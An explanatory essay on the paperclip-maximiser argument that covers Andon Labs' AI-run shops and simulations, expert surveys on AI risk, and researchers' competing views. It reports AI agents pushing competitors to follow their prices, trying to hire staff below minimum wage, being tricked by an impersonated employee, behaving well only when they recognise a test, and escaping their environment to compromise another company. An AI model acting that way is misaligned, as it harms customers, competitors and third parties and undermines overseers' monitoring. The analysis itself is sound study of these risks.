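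Robots would remove that obstacle, but language models have so far been poor at directing them. In Butter-Bench, another Andon Labs test, a model controls a robot doing simple household jobs, such as passing the butter. People completed the tasks 95 per cent of the time and the best language model 40 per cent, according to dvmblog (2026). Models turned in circles until they were disoriented. This result was public by April 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since. The test also measures how well a model plans movements around a room, which is a different skill from running a business.

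Vending Times' *Agibot puts six robots through 24-hour convenience store test* (2026) describes a November 2026 livestream in which six G2 robots from the Chinese company Agibot worked in a convenience store for 24 hours, with tasks from stocking shelves to preparing food. The livestream shows that Agibot is willing to try this work in public, but it doesn't establish how often the robots succeed or whether a language model could run the shop and the robots together.

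### More money, more power and enough

The simulated traders are better evidence for instrumental convergence than the starving agents on the grid, because the traders had a goal that power would help them achieve. Opus 5 became a wholesaler without being told to, and offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. But such tactics are common in commerce, and models have read about them. A model that imitates a ruthless businessman would behave much like one that has worked out for itself why control is useful.

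The real machines gave milder results. Andon Labs reported in 2025 that its agents sought new markets and more customers, as a growing business would, but "never" went beyond that. None tried to collect sensitive information from customers, and none refused maintenance or shutdown. After hearing about thefts from its fridge, Claudius did try to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It backed down when an employee told it that it had no authority to hire anyone.

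It is still unknown whether any of these agents would stop once they had enough money. Their instructions set no amount beyond which more would be worthless, and the agents running real shops mostly struggled to make any. The simulation ends after a year, so it can't show what a successful agent would do with a fortune and no deadline. Unlike a stock of paperclips, the simulated money exists only as a balance in the program, so an agent's behaviour can't reveal whether it wants the money or the record of it.

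Poor memory and false beliefs limited these agents and lost them money, while restricted permissions stopped some of the worst mistakes. In one case, people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each, but no order went through because a person had to make the final purchase. Luna has more freedom. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website, Luna describes making dozens of decisions a day and taking the difficult ones to a human board.

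Trained values mattered too, though less consistently. Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. Its eagerness to please also kept it from exploiting its customers, but that protection was largely absent from Opus 5's dealings. The two cases differ in model, instructions and customers, so we can't tell which difference mattered most. They still undermine the hope that training a model to be helpful will by itself stop it from pursuing money at other people's expense.

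### What the companies publish

Nearly all of these cases come from Andon Labs, alone or with Anthropic, and both have something to sell. Anthropic sells Claude, and in September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand their businesses over to AI agents. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes Andon Market as a shop with no clear purpose except as marketing for Andon Labs. An employee there told Axios that "We're not pushing sales" (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026), so the shop's losses are a poor measure of what an AI could earn.

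The companies also choose which conversations to publish. The reported failures are fairly credible, since they embarrass the people who published them and visiting journalists saw some of them. Reports that nothing worse happened deserve less confidence. Andon Labs used other language models to monitor its agents, and acknowledges that this monitoring covers only short stretches of conversation and often can't establish whether an agent's claims are true. Seven machines are also too few to rule out rare events. Even if each machine independently had a one-in-three chance of producing a serious attempt to gain power, there would be about a 6 per cent chance that none of the seven did.

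New models come out faster than they can be tested in real businesses. Five days after Anthropic announced Opus 5, Andon Labs published its simulated results for the model, but Luna was still running on Sonnet 4.6 after four months of trading.

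## What surveys and named experts say

Most polls about AI risk measure how likely people think a catastrophe is. We learn little about the paperclip maximiser from the answers, because someone who expects a catastrophe may be thinking of engineered viruses or a war. A few surveys also cover what researchers think of the argument itself.

### Russell's genie

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who have published machine-learning papers four times since 2016. In October 2023, its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* showed about half of the respondents a passage by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. Russell writes that the worry is that machines will make very effective decisions, not that they will become conscious. This worries him because a machine's utility function may not match human values, which are hard to pin down, and because any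 sufficiently capable system will try to stay in existence and gain resources, since both help it with its task.

He then says that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that people may care a great deal about one of those. He compares the result to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp.

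Suppose a factory has 100 units of electricity to divide between its wire presses and the staff's heating, and each unit used by the presses makes ten paperclips. With 20 units for heating, the factory makes 800 paperclips. With none, it makes 1,000, so a machine whose only goal is to maximise paperclips turns the heating off. The colour of the factory door doesn't affect how much electricity the presses get, so the machine has no reason to change it.

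AI Impacts asked whether the argument points at an important problem, and 1,322 people answered:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 5% |
| Not an important problem | 9% |
| Moderately important | 32% |
| Very important | 41% |
| Among the most important in the field | 13% |

Respondents were less sure that anyone should work on the problem now. About 31 per cent thought this more valuable than working on other problems in AI, and 30 per cent less valuable. Fifty-seven per cent thought the problem harder than other problems in AI.

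Few machine-learning researchers, then, dismiss the argument. But in his passage Russell assumes that the machine has an objective and pursues it, and describes what would follow. Someone could call the problem very important while doubting that powerful AI will tend to have goals about the world. Russell's genie also does what it is told, like the machine in the factory story, which Yudkowsky has rejected as a misreading of his example. The survey included no question about a machine with a goal that nobody gave it.

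Another question was more relevant to whether AI would seek resources. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports which of 11 traits roughly 650 respondents expected in the most advanced AI systems of 2043. Some 82 per cent thought it likely or very likely that at least some of these systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median answer below an even chance. Russell's second reason implies that a capable enough system would take such actions. Respondents may have doubted that systems would be capable enough by 2043, or thought that a problem can be important without being likely.

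### Who answered, and how much the wording matters

AI Impacts wrote to 20,066 people who had published at six leading venues in 2022, and offered each $50. About 1,600 addresses failed. Of the other 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15 per cent.

Of the 1,322 people who answered, 54 per cent called Russell's problem very important or ranked it among the most important. With that many answers, random sampling error is less than three percentage points either way, but the people who didn't reply could change the result much more. If only 40 per cent of them would have said the same, the figure for everyone asked would be about 42 per cent.

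Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey might be biased towards an alarmist view. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, the survey's leader, Katja Grace, replies that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress and that 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of superhuman machines also gave the same median probability of human extinction or something similar as the whole sample, 5 per cent. These checks are a good answer to the charge that worried people produced the 5 per cent figure, but they support the answers about Russell's passage only indirectly, because they concern the questions about extinction.

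The wording of those questions seems to have produced inconsistent answers. One group gave a median probability of 5 per cent that AI advances would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. A different group gave 10 per cent for the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, even though losing control is only one way for AI to cause that outcome and so can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Respondents' forecasts of progress are also only a rough guide, because they can shift quickly. Grace and colleagues report that respondents to the 2022 survey gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the survey a year later, that date was 2047.

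A University College London survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the existential threat was not their main worry. AI Impacts notes that only 4 per cent of those invited to the survey replied. The two results are compatible anyway, since a researcher can think Russell's problem very important and still worry more about fake news. In AI Impacts' own survey, 86 per cent thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

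AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the 2023 answers as its measure of expert opinion. It compared them with answers from 241 language models, but the models' answers can't replace a newer survey, because the models were probably trained on the old one.

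### Who has heard of instrumental convergence

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that asked 111 AI experts how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10 per cent replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics. Only about ten were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that also supported Field's work.

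Some 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract describes the 21 per cent as everyone who had heard of it, which doesn't match the detailed results.) Field also asked the experts to rate statements from 1, strongly disagree, to 5, strongly agree:

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
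|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups differ least over whether drives for self-preservation and control will emerge, and much more over whether people could switch such a machine off. Half the sample expected these drives to emerge, although most hardly knew the term "instrumental convergence".

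Experts who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one, so familiarity statistically accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. Experts familiar with the term were also less likely to think that AIs will be tools without goals (29 per cent, compared with 41 per cent of the others). If the familiar group is the 21 per cent who knew the term well or fairly well, it contains about 23 people, so a 12-point gap could easily arise by chance.

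Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The correlation can't establish this, because worried people may choose to read about AI safety, or a person's job may determine both what they read and what they fear. A gap could appear even if learning the term changed nobody's mind. Suppose ten safety researchers all know the term and none of them thinks the risks are overstated. Among 100 other experts, 14 know the term, and half of those 14 and half of the other 86 think the risks are overstated. Then 7 of the 24 people who know the term, or 29 per cent, think the risks are overstated, compared with 50 per cent of the rest.

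Field also ran an experiment, which is a better test of cause and effect. He randomly assigned each expert one of four short readings, including a piece by Russell on AI alignment and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. With about 22 people per reading, he could have detected only a large effect, and reading for a few minutes is a weak substitute for knowing the subject.

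The same split between tools and agents appeared in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a larger 2026 study that consulted 272 experts over several rounds. On the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, one expert complained that there is no unified theory of how goals emerge. Another thought that AI has no goals of its own, and that any harm would therefore come from human values imprinted on the model.

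### Where prominent thinkers part ways

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces disagreement about losing control of AI to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and how people will deploy it. The paperclip maximiser argument divides the question differently, into four claims: (1) an agent can have a goal about the world, (2) powerful AI will tend to have one, (3) pursuing such a goal without limit is catastrophic, and (4) the systems people build resemble such an agent. The people in this table don't use this numbering, so the entries are inferences from their arguments.

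| | 1. Possible | 2. Likely in powerful AI | 3. Catastrophic | 4. Like real systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept for superintelligence built by current methods |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No clear view | Doubt | Doubt that the AI would succeed | Deny |
| LeCun | Accepts | Accepts for agents designed that way | Denies that it would seek dominance | Denies |
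| Mitchell | Doubts it for a superintelligence | Doubts | No clear view | Doubts |

### Goals nobody chose

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that training gives AI goals nobody chose. They compare training with evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food and left people with a taste for sweetness. People now make sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy.

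The comparison supports the claim that a training process can produce a preference it wasn't selecting for. It also supports the objection from sensory data, since somebody who eats sucralose gets the signal without the food, like the machine that hangs up the photograph. But people have built factories to make sucralose, so a goal about sensations can still lead an agent to rearrange the world if that is the best way to get them.

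Several researchers at AI companies now share part of this worry. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers the risk from present models low, but puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Common Dreams. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who led the work on the diamond in the vault, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A system with many muddled goals could also escape control, so these warnings don't depend on an AI having a single pointless goal.

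*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) mentioned the paperclip problem and asked why practitioners weren't scared. By contrast, in July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI's capabilities may grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories were self-selected, so their number doesn't show what a typical employee thinks.

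### Slow institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a separate, highly autonomous species. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, discusses a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI has to behave well in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a machine that takes orders too literally would never get control of much.

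This is a strong reply to the story of the obedient factory AI, but a weaker one to the possibility of a system that behaves well when it recognises a test, as some Claude models seem to do. Events in the summer of 2026 fit both views. Axios reports that OpenAI paused parts of its development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI did respond to the failure, but only after its agents had harmed another company.

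In a newer statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will be limited by how fast people and organisations change. For instance, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected them.

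Their argument bears mainly on claim 3, because a paperclip maximiser would have to overcome all of society's obstacles to do the most harm. Some of those obstacles only stop those who respect them. A drug company waits for a regulator's approval, but a machine that cared only about paperclips would wait only if defying the regulator was likely to leave it with fewer paperclips. The machine would still need time to run experiments and build factories.

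These critics also don't rely on engineers being able to give AI the right goals. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025) agree with forecasters of much faster progress that alignment remains unsolved, and recommend that AI not control critical systems on its own. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and his colleagues treat alignment as one defence among many and want society's resilience to become central.

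### Drives and good sense

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, put the probability of an AI catastrophe below 1 per cent in a 2023 post that Field cites. That number doesn't show which claim he rejects, but he doesn't reject the first one. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes an agent that predicts future states of the world and picks the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Part of the cost is hard-wired, so the agent can't change it. This is close to Hibbard's model-based utility function and has the same difficulty of picking out the right things in a model that the agent learns for itself.

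LeCun objects to the idea that such an agent would want to dominate people. In a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that animals have drives for survival and dominance because they evolved in competition with each other, and that AI has no such history. That is a good reason not to expect a machine to value survival for its own sake, but the instrumental convergence argument is only that it would seek survival as a means to other goals.

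Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, questions the orthogonality thesis, the claim that intelligence and goals can vary independently. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she argued that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests that pure rationality can be separated from the emotions and cultural influences that shape people's aims. If she is right, a machine clever enough to take over the world would not have a goal as senseless as maximising paperclips. Müller and Cannon reached a similar conclusion by asking why such a machine couldn't reflect on its goal.

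Human minds are the only evidence for Mitchell's view, and language models develop very differently. Mitchell explains in *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review, that a model learns by guessing the missing last word of a text. Its abilities can be very uneven as a result. Models can now do original mathematics, yet the one that runs the shop in San Francisco keeps mistaking an electrical cover for a coaster. If machines can be this good at one skill and this bad at another that usually accompanies it in people, they might also have great ability without good sense about what is worth doing.
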